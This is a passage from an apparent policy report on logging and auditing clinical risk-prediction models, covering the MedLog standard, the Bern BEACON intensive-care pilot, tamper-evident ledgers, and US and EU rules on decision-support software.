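The last row matters because a newly trained model will also differ from the old one in ways unrelated to the fault. If a patient's score rises from 0.04 to 0.12, part of the increase may come from the new training data. Repairing only the fault in the spring version shows how much the fault itself changed the score.

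The correction to kidney waiting times had a small version of this problem. A hospital could drop the race term from an old equation or use the 2021 equation, whose developers had also recalculated the other weights. The two methods can give slightly different estimates, so a patient with an estimate near 20 might qualify under only one of them. The network accepted any race-neutral equation.

To reproduce a score, the hospital also needs the program that prepared the data, including its rule for missing values. For an alert, it needs the threshold in force at the time as well. A rank requires still more records, as with the UK liver score, whose weights change. Unless the software logs each run automatically, staff would have to assemble all of this years later.

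Even with complete records, the American policy restores only waiting time. It includes no attempt to identify the kidneys a patient missed, which would require reconstructing every past list on which she ranked too low. Evans's four extra years count towards future offers, but nobody reopened the offers made while her starting date was wrong.

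## Logging each prediction: the Bern intensive care pilot

Hospitals could recalculate when a kidney patient's wait should have begun because an old laboratory report contained nearly everything they needed. An intensive care model that scores patients every five minutes produces no such report. Unless the hospital saves each prediction as the model makes it, a doctor who asks a month later why her patient scored low at two in the morning will have little evidence to examine.

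### What an access log leaves out

Many electronic health records keep a log of who opened a patient's chart, when, and what they did there. Noori and colleagues cite studies that used such logs to find which work practices are associated with longer hospital stays or slower care.

For patient B in the invented ward, the access log might show that his doctor opened his chart at 02:14 and looked at his blood results. It would not contain the lactate value the model received, the model version or the score of 0.04. The model ran as a scheduled job at 02:00, when nobody had the chart open, so the log might have no entry for the prediction.

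An investigator needs a prediction log to find out how the algorithm produced the score. An access log can help show whether anyone saw the score and what they did next.

### One record in nine fields

Noori and colleagues proposed MedLog, a standard format for prediction logs, in October 2025 and have since revised it. They modelled it on syslog, the protocol networked computers use to send event records to a central log. Noori's co-authors include an Epic employee and Karandeep Singh, who helped audit Epic's first sepsis model.

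Each run of a model produces one record with nine fields. This is an invented record for patient B:

| Field | Contents | Use in a replay |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Record 7731, part of ward run 212; data retrieved 01:59, model run 02:00 | Gives the time and links B's record to those of patients A and C |
| Model | Ward deterioration model, version 3.2, with a link to its description | Identifies the program to load |
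| User | Scheduled job for the emergency team's list | Shows that the run was automatic |
| Target | Patient B | Identifies the patient |
| Inputs | Age 50; lactate 1, sampled 17:00, reported 17:40 | Gives the values to enter again and shows their age |
| Artifacts | Log-odds −3.3; lactate −1.07 and age −0.50 against the ward average | Helps to locate the fault if the results differ |
| Outputs | Risk 0.0356, displayed as 0.04; rank 3 of 3; reason displayed "low lactate" | Gives the result that the replay should match |
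| Outcomes | Collapsed 06:10; lactate 4 at 06:20 | Not needed for the replay, but suggests what to change in it |
| Feedback | Doctor's comment, 02:20: "Looks worse than this" | Not needed for the replay, but shows that someone doubted the score |

In MedLog, "target" means the patient, not the outcome the developers built the model to predict. To find that outcome, the investigator would have to follow the link in the model field to the model's description.

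The software builds the record from a series of messages. The first creates the record before the model calculates anything, and fills in the header, model, user, target and inputs. Later messages carry the same record number and add the artifacts and outputs, then the doctor's comment and finally the collapse. If the program crashes during the calculation, the record still exists but has no output, so an investigator can tell a patient who scored low from one who never got a score.

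To replay the prediction, the investigator loads version 3.2 and enters an age of 50 and a lactate of 1. The result is 0.0356 again, so the program worked as intended. Entering a lactate of 4 instead raises the score to 0.29. The investigator then uses the run number to find the records of A and C from the same minute and sees that, with that score, B would have ranked second. MedLog makes the run number optional, but without it the investigator could reproduce B's score and still not know which patients he was ranked against.

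### BEACON and the ageing blood test

The University Hospital of Bern used MedLog to record every prediction from BEACON, the intensive care model that recomputes its scores every five minutes. The pilot lasted 114 days and produced 223,840 records for 212 patients. That is an average of about 1,056 records per patient, or 88 hours of predictions.

BEACON warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. It defines circulatory failure as lactate above 2 plus either low blood pressure or a need for drugs to support the circulation. A monitor can measure blood pressure continuously, but a lactate result requires a blood sample. According to *Prediction of Blood Lactate Values in Critically Ill Patients* (2021), continuous lactate monitoring was not yet available, and testing at fixed intervals is rarely appropriate. An old lactate result therefore often reflects normal care for a patient who seemed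 stable.

Noori and colleagues looked at predictions made within the eight hours before a patient's circulation failed. When the last lactate result was less than two hours old, the average predicted risk was 0.18. When it was more than 22 hours old, the average was 0.01, although these patients were also about to deteriorate.

They conclude that BEACON partly uses the time since the last test as a sign of how worried the doctors are. Doctors test patients they are worried about, so a long gap between tests usually means a patient is doing well. Epic's first sepsis model relied on doctors' suspicions in a similar way. A doctor who watched a BEACON score fall overnight might think her patient was improving when the only change was the time since his last blood test.

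The averages don't prove that the gap alone lowered the scores. They come from 8,718 records of 72 patients, and those who went 22 hours without a lactate test may also have had better blood pressure or a lower last lactate. To separate these explanations, an investigator could take one logged prediction, change the time since the last lactate test from one hour to 23, leave everything else unchanged and run the model again. The published analysis doesn't include this check.

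### Why the earlier test missed it

The developers had suspected the problem years before. *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (Hyland, Faltys and colleagues, 2019) described the model behind BEACON's circulatory warnings. According to Noori and colleagues, the developers altered their test data to imitate measurements taken at regular intervals, and found that the timing of tests had only a minor effect.

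However, if the last blood pressure or lactate result was too old to rely on, they had labelled that moment "ambiguous" and left it out of both training and testing. On the ward, BEACON had to produce a score at those moments too.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes 1,000 predictions shortly before patients deteriorate. It warns in 90% of the 900 cases with a fresh lactate result and in 10% of the 100 cases with an old one. Developers who leave out the cases with old results will report that the model catches 90% of cases. Including them lowers the figure only to 82%, which could be mistaken for an ordinary difference between hospitals. The developers would find the fault only by calculating the figure separately for fresh and old results. The Bern team could do this because its log included the time since each patient's last test.

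### Too many alarms, then none

Clinicians in Bern had complained that BEACON often sounded an alarm just after a patient arrived. The log showed the same pattern, with 16.5% of all alarms coming in the first hour. If alarms had been spread evenly over an average stay, about 1% would have come in that hour.

These early alarms did not help staff tell which patients would develop organ failure. In the first hour, there was about one alarm for every six patients, both among those who later developed it and among those who didn't. Doctors are usually at the bedside then, so the hospital stopped sending them alerts during that hour. This seems sensible, but a missing alert could now be due to a low score, an earlier alarm or the new rule. The log therefore has to keep the alarms that the rule suppressed and the date it began.

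Within four hours of an alarm for circulatory failure, 74% of patients had a new lactate test, compared with 60% after randomly chosen times without an alarm in the same patients' stays. After the team adjusted for the time since the last test, testing was 1.84 times as frequent after an alarm (95% interval 1.29 to 2.62).

The alarm may have prompted the test, or falling blood pressure may have both set off the alarm and led a doctor to order the test anyway. The pilot ran inside a randomised trial in which intensive care units take turns using BEACON's alerts, but the pilot's records come only from periods when staff received them. If the hospital also calculated alarms silently in the other periods, researchers could compare testing after alarms that doctors saw with testing after alarms they didn't.

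If alarms do prompt tests, a low score could help keep itself low. A patient whose lactate result is old gets a lower score, so no alarm sounds, nobody has a new reason to take blood, and the result gets older still. The team fixed the first-hour alarms, which had annoyed the staff, but describes no similar change for the low scores, which no clinician had reported. Possible remedies are to display the age of the lactate result next to the score, or to replace the score with a request for a new test after a certain number of hours.

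The log also showed that BEACON was less accurate for women. Its AUC for circulatory failure was 0.81 for women and 0.87 for men. In one 18-day period the gap grew to 0.311 and briefly set off the team's statistical warning, then narrowed. Noori and colleagues think small numbers probably caused this spike, since the whole pilot included only 64 women.

### Other pilots

The same team tried MedLog in three other places, where the models did very different jobs.

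| Place | What the model does | Patients | Records | A finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho Chi Minh City | Warns of worsening tetanus, using a sensor that the patient wears | 15 | 3,406 | Alerts stayed frequent while patients recovered |
| San Diego | Fills in sepsis quality reports, using a language model | 60 | 3,766 | Repeated answers agreed 95.4% of the time |
| New York | Predicts missed appointments | 791,319 | 2,914,264 | Patients missed 58.5% of evening appointments, against a prediction of 31.7% |

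The New York pilot shows that a large health system can log a simple model at scale. In San Diego, when the language model had to identify an infection, its answers to the same question agreed only 86.4% of the time. A different answer on replay would not by itself show that anyone had changed the model or the data, so an investigator would need the original answers.

In Ho Chi Minh City, the software created a record only when the predicted probability passed 50%. If a patient deteriorated without ever reaching that level, nobody could use the log to find out why their score had stayed low.

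### Running an old model again

Even a complete record doesn't explain why a model gives an input the weight it does. BEACON's records include a measure of each input's importance, but this is an after-the-fact explanation with the same weaknesses as SHAP values. A replay is more reliable for finding out what would have changed one score, but it can't show whether the developers chose the right outcome to predict, or whether a pattern like the low risk for asthma patients reflects the disease or its treatment.

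To replay a prediction, the hospital must also keep the old program working, including the step that turns BEACON's measurements into features. When Bern changed its data system in 2024, its staff had to match the model's inputs to the new one. If an investigator fed old data through the new matching rules, the features might differ even though the model was the same.

Corrections to the chart cause a different problem if a record contains only a pointer to a chart value instead of a copy. Suppose the laboratory discovers that it mixed up two samples and changes B's lactate from 1 to 4. The replay now uses the 4 and gives 0.29 instead of 0.04. An investigator who doesn't know about the correction might blame the software. In Bern, the records contained pointers, but the table the team exported for analysis also included the measurements and features themselves.

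A hospital can avoid this by keeping every earlier version of a value. If it can't, it could at least store a fingerprint of the value with the pointer. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the data, and it changes if the data change. The investigator would then know that the 4 was not what the model had received. For a short number like a lactate result, the investigator could recover the original by trying every possible value until one matched the fingerprint. Anyone else with access to the log could do the same, so the fingerprint would hide very little.

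Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, reran an old model to measure the effect of a fault. The model predicts which patients with chronic illnesses will need hospital treatment, and nurses contact those at highest risk first. In March 2023, Clalit's laboratory switched to a new kit for testing an enzyme called LDH, and the results began to drift. A monitoring system detected the drift in the middle of that year. Clalit then ran the model on data from several later dates, with and without a correction for the new kit.

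After 18 months, the drift would have changed the risk scores of nearly 10% of patients by more than 0.1 percentage points, and those of about 1% by more than one point. The effect was small because LDH had little influence on the model's scores. In a log, each result would have looked normal, with a recent date and the value the laboratory reported. To find the fault in one patient's score, an investigator would also have needed to know which kit the laboratory used.

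### Keeping everything or keeping a sample

Noori and colleagues expect MedLog to produce gigabytes or even terabytes of data per hospital per day. They suggest hospitals keep full records during pilots and after updates. Later, hospitals could keep a random sample, or only the runs that look risky, and delete the details sooner than the summaries.

A sample of predictions is often enough to audit a model's average accuracy, but it may be useless for investigating the case of a patient harmed because no alarm sounded. If a model makes a prediction every five minutes and a patient collapses after eight hours of low scores, the model has made 96 predictions in that time.

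| What the hospital keeps | Records left from those eight hours |
|---|---|
| Every run | 96 |
| A random 10% | About 10 |
| A random 1% | About 1, and none at all for 38% of such patients |
| Only runs that set off an alarm | None |

Noori and colleagues warn that keeping only risky runs could hide slow failures among patients the model rates as safe. They also point out that a hospital could seem to reduce its errors just by logging less. Sampling also makes a disputed rank harder to check, because the investigator needs the other patients' records from the same run, and a random sample is unlikely to include them all.

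As a compromise, the hospital could keep everything for a few months, then delete all but a random sample for audits and the whole runs for any patient who deteriorated, died or complained. Staff usually discover a missed deterioration within days, even without an alarm, so the run would still be available. Runs for patients who complain after the deadline may already have been deleted, so the deadline also depends on how long the law requires hospitals to keep records.

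For a model like BEACON, storage is a weak reason to delete anything. Its two parts use roughly 900 features. At eight bytes per feature, the features for all 223,840 predictions would take up about 1.6 gigabytes. Encryption, backups and indexes would add to this, but storage would still be affordable. The case for pointers and sampling is stronger for scans, continuous recordings and the long texts that language models produce, because they take up far more space.

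### Patients' privacy and staff's fear of blame

A better reason to delete records is that they are sensitive. A full log duplicates much of the patient's chart and adds the model's predictions. Noori and colleagues want hospitals to protect it as strictly as the chart and keep it on their own systems. They also warn that outsiders with enough inputs and outputs could copy a company's model or work out whose data the company used to train it.

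They suggest storing pointers in MedLog so that the log can remain separate from the legal medical record. They also hope that patients will one day download their MedLog records with their other health data. Hospitals may find it hard to do both, because a log outside the medical record is easier to keep confidential but may be harder for patient B's family to obtain.

MedLog also records what staff did, identifies clinicians where possible, and can include their reactions to each alert. In Ho Chi Minh City, clinicians were more likely to ignore alerts about patients with the most severe tetanus. They may have done so because they already knew how ill these patients were, although the figures alone look bad. If managers used such figures to judge individual doctors, some doctors might click on every alert and stop writing honest comments. Noori and colleagues recommend that clinicians have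 a strong say in how the hospital governs the log.

Lawyers may also worry about the log because, if B's family sued, his record would show that a doctor had doubted the score almost four hours before B collapsed. But the same record could protect the doctor, because it shows that she spoke up and that the list put two other patients ahead of hers. A hospital that kept no log would have to defend a score it couldn't explain. Noori and colleagues count managing legal liability among the benefits of logging.

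### Detecting changes to the log

When a log might become evidence, the people who run it may be tempted to alter it. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to make changes detectable. The system supervises a language model that arranges care, for example by preparing the papers to move a patient to a nursing facility, and checks each step against the hospital's rules. It is not meant for risk scores, but its log, called a ledger, would work equally well for predictions.

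Each entry in the ledger includes a fingerprint of the entry before it. A simplified calculation shows why this helps. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the new score in hundredths, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The first entry uses zero as the previous fingerprint. Suppose someone at the software company later changes B's 02:00 score from 0.04 to 0.24.

| Time | Original score | Original fingerprint | Altered score | Fingerprint after the change |
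|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | 4 | 4 | 24 | 24 |
| 02:05 | 4 | 31 | 4 | 69 |
| 02:10 | 3 | 91 | 3 | 8 |

The scores at 02:05 and 02:10 are the same as before, but their fingerprints no longer match. Real fingerprints are so long that nobody could realistically find a false entry with the same fingerprint. ClinGuard also adds a digital signature to each entry to show which part of the system wrote it.

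Someone with full control of the system could still replace the whole ledger along with the software that checks it, or cut off the most recent entries. Wu and colleagues therefore want the hospital to send the latest fingerprint regularly to an outside organisation. If that organisation had received 91 at 02:10, the mismatch would expose a rewritten ledger whose last fingerprint was 8. They also call for storage that nobody can overwrite and a separate copy that the hospital's oversight staff can read. If a nurse had typed the wrong lactate value, the ledger would still preserve the error, because none of these measures checks whether an entry was true when the software wrote it.

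So far the team has tested the ledger's speed. Adding an entry took less than 0.04 milliseconds, even with 100,000 entries already in the ledger, and checking all 100,000 took about two thirds of a second. At that rate, a hospital could check a ledger the size of the whole Bern pilot in under two seconds. The team found no errors in the untampered ledger, but it reports no test in which someone altered or removed entries. Nobody has used ClinGuard to care for patients yet. Three of its authors have applied for a patent on the methods.

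The researchers tested whether ClinGuard could catch faulty proposals from the language model. They took 200 proposals based on artificial patients and 100 based on real records, and made five versions of each, every one with a different fault. ClinGuard caught 91.1% of the faulty versions based on artificial patients and 87.4% of those based on real records. It caught every version that used an outdated copy of the patient's data. That check would not have helped patient B, because at 02:00 his chart contained no newer lactate result. The model's copy of his data was up to date even though the blood sample was nine hours old.

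A hospital would also need to change one of ClinGuard's safety rules before using it for warnings. ClinGuard blocks an action if it can't write to its ledger. That is reasonable for a transfer to a nursing facility, which can wait until someone repairs the system, but not for an alarm about failing circulation. Noori and colleagues want MedLog to send alerts without delay even when there is a problem with the log, which means some alerts may go out without a complete record.

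## United States rules on decision support software

The hospital in Bern chose to log its predictions. American hospitals can do the same, but none of the four federal rules most relevant to the doctor's problem requires it. One rule defines which software counts as a medical device, and another specifies what record systems must disclose about predictive tools. The other two cover discrimination and the security of patients' data.

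### The independent-review test

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and reviews many of them before companies can sell them. In 2016 Congress took some software out of the legal definition of a device. According to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the software has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
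2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or recommends what to do.
4. It is intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that nobody relies primarily on the software to diagnose or treat a patient.

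Software must meet the fourth condition to avoid device regulation, but the condition doesn't give clinicians a right to check a low rank. If a developer can't meet it, the software becomes a device and the FDA may examine whether it is safe and works, but the doctor may still see only a number. The condition also depends on what the software is intended to do, and its wording doesn't require the developer to prove that clinicians can carry out the review. In the Michigan experiment, many clinicians followed a biased model even when they saw its heat maps.

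The exemption covers only software for professionals. According to the landing page for FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's existing policies still apply to device software meant for patients or caregivers. A transplant score calculator for patients could therefore be subject to device rules that don't apply to a version for surgeons.

The FDA has published advice on how to meet the fourth condition. Frier Levitt, another law firm, says the agency recommends that developers disclose information including the software's intended use and patients, its inputs, and a description of its algorithm. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the software should also give the clinician relevant information about the individual patient, along with what is known and unknown.

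Software that followed that last recommendation could have helped patient B in the invented ward by showing his doctor how old his lactate result was. But the FDA's recommendations are not binding, and they concern what the clinician can see while using the software. They don't require the hospital to save what was on the screen, so an investigator who arrived three weeks later might find no record of it.

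### Risk scores and urgent decisions

The FDA's September 2022 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, was strict about software like the ward list. It treated a risk score for a specific disease or condition as a specific diagnostic output, so software that produced one failed the third condition, however clear its explanation was. A program that gave a patient a 4% chance of sepsis was therefore a device, although one that listed treatment options for a doctor to consider could be exempt.

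Software for urgent decisions also counted as a device. JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* summarises the reasoning that automation bias increases in an emergency because the user doesn't have time to consider other information properly. A sepsis alarm was therefore a device even if a doctor with enough time could have followed its calculation.

Critics replied that the third condition, as Congress wrote it, doesn't mention risk scores or urgency. They argued that the FDA had added conditions of its own and was holding back useful software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that they included the chairman of the Senate health committee. The critics have a point about the third condition, but urgency does matter for the fourth, because a doctor with two minutes can't independently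 review much, whatever the developer has disclosed.

On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on decision support software. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), Gonzalez and Newberger found it unusual that the agency had not asked for public comment, since the changes were more than minor. The FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a way to promote AI innovation, although the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI.

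The revision relaxed enforcement in two areas:

- **Single recommendations.** According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the FDA will ease enforcement for certain software that recommends one diagnosis or treatment instead of several options.
- **Predictions.** Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* reports that the agency will also use "enforcement discretion" for certain prediction software. This means that it doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements, even if the software may legally be a device.

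The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is dated 29 January and supersedes the version of 6 January.

The statute has not changed, so the FDA could withdraw its leniency without going back to Congress. The revision may also do little to help the maker of the ward list, because a list that sends an emergency team to two patients tonight leaves a doctor no time to look into the reasons, unlike a tool that predicts a patient's risk over ten years.

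### A label with 31 entries

The second rule applied to electronic record systems. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), sets the certification requirements for these systems. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. According to ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule*, certified systems support care at more than 96% of American hospitals.

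ONC published HTI-1 in the Federal Register on 9 January 2024. The rule defines a predictive tool broadly, as any technology that learns relationships from training data and produces an output such as a prediction, a classification or a recommendation (quoted in Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). From January 2025, developers who supplied such a tool with a certified system had to give users "source attributes", which are facts about where the tool came from and how well it worked. There are 31 of these attributes in nine categories, according to Mondaq's *ONC Steps Into AI Regulation by Imposing Requirements for Predictive Decision Support*.

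| Category | What the developer had to describe |
|---|---|
| Details and output | Who developed and funded the tool, and what it produces |
| Purpose | Its intended use, patients and users, and its role in the decision |
| Out-of-scope use | Known risks, and situations in which users should be careful |
| Development and inputs | How the developers chose the training data, and whether the inputs include traits such as race or age |
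| Fairness in development | What the developers did to reduce bias |
| External validation | Who tested the tool on other data, and where |
| Performance | How accurate and fair it was in those tests |
| Maintenance | How often someone checks its accuracy and fairness in use |
| Updates | How often the developers update or correct it |

HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that users had to be able to read the descriptions in plain language, either on the screen or through a link. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to say "show me the source attributes!" to their managers and developers. A hospital could let a limited group of staff edit the descriptions. The rule gave patients no right to see them.

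The label could also be empty. If a hospital installed another company's tool, its record system had to have fields for the tool's attributes, but the record system's developer did not have to obtain them. ONC had considered requiring systems to show clearly when this information was missing. It dropped that idea, according to Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*. A nurse who opened a blank label might not know whether the tool was untested or the results had not been entered.

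### The end of the requirement

In December 2025, less than a year after the labels became compulsory, ONC proposed to abolish them. The proposal, HHS's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), is usually called HTI-5. It would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revised seven. ONC received more than 6,400 comments, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

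Many of these persuaded the office to keep other requirements, but not the labels. The final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes only 14 criteria and takes effect on 28 December 2026. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) confirms that the rule ends every source-attribute requirement. Developers also no longer have to manage the risks of their predictive tools as a condition of certification. Some will probably keep their labels, which the rule still allows.

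National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that ONC acted mainly because developers had said most clinical users did not engage with the information. ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for anti-discrimination law, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an opinion essay. The essay points out that many of the tools built into record systems fall outside the FDA's device review, so ONC has left responsibility for those tools to an agency that doesn't examine them.

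The requirement could return in some form. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that ONC may revisit AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6. The department could propose that rule before the end of 2026, but it is unclear whether the rule would include new disclosure requirements.

### Who read the labels?

The evidence that nobody used the labels is weak. It came largely from developers, who had to pay for writing them, and it concerned use by clinicians. Nonalgorithmic reports that some people who commented on the proposal thought the real readers were the hospital staff who buy tools and check their safety. A hospital committee might reject two models because of their labels, then choose a better one after five members read its label once. If that model then produced 100,000 scores, almost none of them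 would lead anyone to open the label.

The labels' defenders have not shown that this happens often, either. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement, which suggests that hospitals valued it but doesn't show that they used the labels. The essay gives no count of hospitals that chose or rejected a tool because of its label.

Research from before the labels became compulsory suggests that hospitals often lacked information they needed. In 2022, Lu and colleagues compared Epic's documentation for 12 of its models with published reporting guidelines and found that it included well under half of the recommended items. Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that about two thirds of American hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias; a hospital that does neither depends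 entirely on the developer's information.

Voluntary labels existed before HTI-1 and will outlast it. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed "model cards", short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it works for different groups. A year later a team at Duke University designed a one-page label for clinicians, with a summary of the model, its accuracy and warnings about when not to use it. The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies, has since published its own template.

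A voluntary card can be better than the federal label because its designers can adapt it to one model and one group of readers. But the developer decides whether to write one and which results to include. If one company reports accuracy before treatment started and another reports accuracy over the whole hospital stay, a buyer can't compare them. Epic's first sepsis model looked accurate when measured over the whole stay, but no better than chance when measured before treatment started. HTI-1 only partly solved this problem. It prescribed the headings, which made a missing one easy to spot, but it let developers choose the measures.

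Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to put the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every update. That could work well for a large hospital system, but a small rural hospital that can't stay open without its record software has less power to insist on these terms.

### Discrimination and the list of inputs

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which include nearly all hospitals. A 2024 rule issued under it applies this to "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers simple formulas as well as AI. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts both to find out which of their tools use inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. HTI-5 leaves this duty in place.

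The rule clearly covers the old kidney equations, which include a race term. It would also cover the invented ward model, which uses age. The care-management score that Obermeyer and colleagues audited is harder to identify, because a hospital searching its tools for racial inputs would have missed it. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such a score, but someone must first discover the problem.

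Abolishing the labels makes it harder for a hospital to find out which of its tools use race, sex or age. One of the attributes on the labels disclosed this, and in 2024 ONC told clinicians that the attributes could help them comply with the anti-discrimination rule. ONC now cites the same rule as a reason for dropping the labels. Hospitals will still have to find out which tools use these inputs, but developers will no longer have to tell them as a condition of certification.

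A hospital that fully meets the duty may still be unable to answer a question about one patient. It might know that the ward model uses age, and have checked that this does not harm older patients, but still not know how much B's age lowered his score on a particular night or that his blood result was old.

### What the privacy rules record

The fourth rule, under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), comes closest to requiring a log. Hospitals must have ways to record and examine activity in computer systems that contain patients' health information. These audit controls exist mainly to catch people who look at records without a good reason.

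A model's reading of a patient's record every five minutes arguably counts as such activity. But the rule doesn't specify what an entry must contain, and a hospital can comply by keeping an ordinary access log, which would not contain patient B's score or the data used to calculate it.

ONC also requires that certified record systems can produce audit reports. Franco and Pitman (2026), in *ASTP/ONC's Year-End Moves Mark a Strategic Pivot in Federal Health IT Policy*, list this requirement among the criteria ONC proposed to drop. Epstein Becker Green's *The HTI-5 Proposed Rules* explains that ONC thought its privacy and security criteria had become complicated and expensive and gave users a false sense of security. The final rule kept them all. Hospitals' own duties under HIPAA would have continued anyway, because HTI-5 governs only software certification.

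### The six questions under each rule

The table shows the most a doctor who doubted a patient's rank could get under each rule. The label column describes the rule before 28 December 2026.

| Question | FDA guidance | HTI-1 label | Section 1557 | HIPAA audit controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which data, and how old? | Relevant patient data and gaps, on the screen | Some kinds of input | Whether race, age and similar traits are inputs | Who opened the chart |
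| 2. Which version ran? | Nothing | How often the tool changes | Nothing | Nothing |
| 3. Which target? | Purpose and method in general | What the output means | Nothing | Nothing |
| 4. How did the inputs move this score? | Method in general | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 5. Which ranking rule? | Nothing specific | Intended role in the decision | Nothing | Nothing |
| 6. How accurate for such patients? | Test results | Accuracy and fairness, if anyone tested them | A duty to look for discrimination | Nothing |

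Most of the answers describe the tool in general. The ward model's label would have been the same for patients A, B and C, and would not have changed after B's new blood test. It could not have shown how old B's result was, which version of the model ran or which patients he was ranked against.

There are two partial exceptions. First, the FDA recommends that software show information about the individual patient, but this information disappears when the screen changes. Second, HTI-1 requires certified systems to let users give feedback on "evidence-based" tools, which apply fixed rules from medical guidelines, and to let the hospital export that feedback. HTI-5 keeps this requirement. HIMSS's summary of the rule lists the export's fields as the tool, the action taken, the user, the date and the place. These fields provide part of a log of individual events, but the requirement covers tools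 such as vaccine reminders, whose rules anyone can look up, and excludes the predictive models whose scores are hardest to reconstruct.

General information about a model is still useful. A complete log of the care-management score would have shown a doctor every input for her patient, but not that the model predicted cost. She could have learned that from an honest description of the output. However, none of the label's 31 attributes directly required developers to state how they had defined the outcome in their training data. Epic could have truthfully described its first model's output as a sepsis score, and readers might still not have learned that the model was trained on billing codes.

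Records of individual decisions can add to what a description of the software provides, as a Medicare pilot shows. The pilot uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. According to Nonalgorithmic, which draws on records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit, the software in Texas approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Of every 38 requests the software had not approved, clinicians approved 22, or 58%. This is not an error rate, because the software may have passed difficult requests to clinicians on purpose. Calculating it required a record of what the software did with each request and what the reviewer did next, which even a complete description of the software would not include.

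### Burden and trade secrets

HHS estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion. This is the present value of savings that continue indefinitely, equal to about $108 million a year (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The figure covers the whole rule, including many requirements unrelated to AI, so it overstates what the labels cost.

The rules did burden developers, who had to describe every predictive tool under 31 headings, keep the descriptions up to date and review how they managed the risks. A large company can give this work to a department, but a start-up with one good model may have to give it to the people improving that model. If clinicians ignore the descriptions, the same effort might have done more good elsewhere.

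Hospitals reply that the work has to be done anyway and, without the label, will be done many times. Suppose a developer needs 40 hours to write a label, and each customer would need five hours to get the same facts by letter and negotiation. The 95 organisations using Epic's second sepsis model would together spend 475 hours, almost twelve times as long as the developer. Abolishing the label would save time overall if only a few customers wanted the information, so it matters who was reading it. Abolishing it is also unlikely to lower hospitals' prices, because ONC's analysis assumes that developers will invest their savings in new technology.

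Developers may also object that a label gives away trade secrets, since every user at every customer could read it. HTI-1 kept this risk fairly small by not requiring the label to include the model's weights or code. The FDA's 2022 guidance went further in principle, because developers who wanted the exemption had to explain the basis for their recommendations in plain language even if the software was proprietary. A company that refused could still sell its product as a medical device.

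Secrecy is a stronger reason not to publish a model than not to record its use. Patient B's lactate result, the time of his blood sample, his score and his rank all come from the hospital's own ward, and a version number reveals nothing about how the model works. A complete log could help someone copy the model, so a developer could fairly ask the hospital to restrict access to the log. But the developer would have little reason to object if the hospital kept B's record and showed it to his doctor.

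## European and UK rules on records and explanations

The European Union's AI Act requires makers of some hospital software to build it so that it can keep logs, which no American rule requires. The Act also gives some patients a right to an explanation. But the logging duty starts in December 2027 at the earliest, and neither provision covers every patient whose ranking is in doubt.

### Two routes into the Act

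The Act's main duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, and there are two ways for hospital software to become one.

One way a hospital algorithm can count as high-risk under the EU AI Act is as a medical device. As Eglovitch (2026) explains in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, an AI device is high-risk if a notified body, an independent assessor, has to approve it before sale. This covers roughly Class IIa devices and above, but not simple Class I devices that makers certify themselves. EU device law puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or higher, so a commercial tool that predicts deterioration or survival would usually be high-risk.

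A hospital that builds its own model may avoid this. According to a table from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025), devices that a hospital makes for its own use don't count as high-risk by this route, because no notified body checks them. The suicide-risk model in Eindhoven might be one of these devices.

The second route is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes emergency healthcare patient triage. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines give as a clear example software that prioritises patients in an emergency department, even if it does not assess them clinically. The draft guidelines exclude tools for managing appointments.

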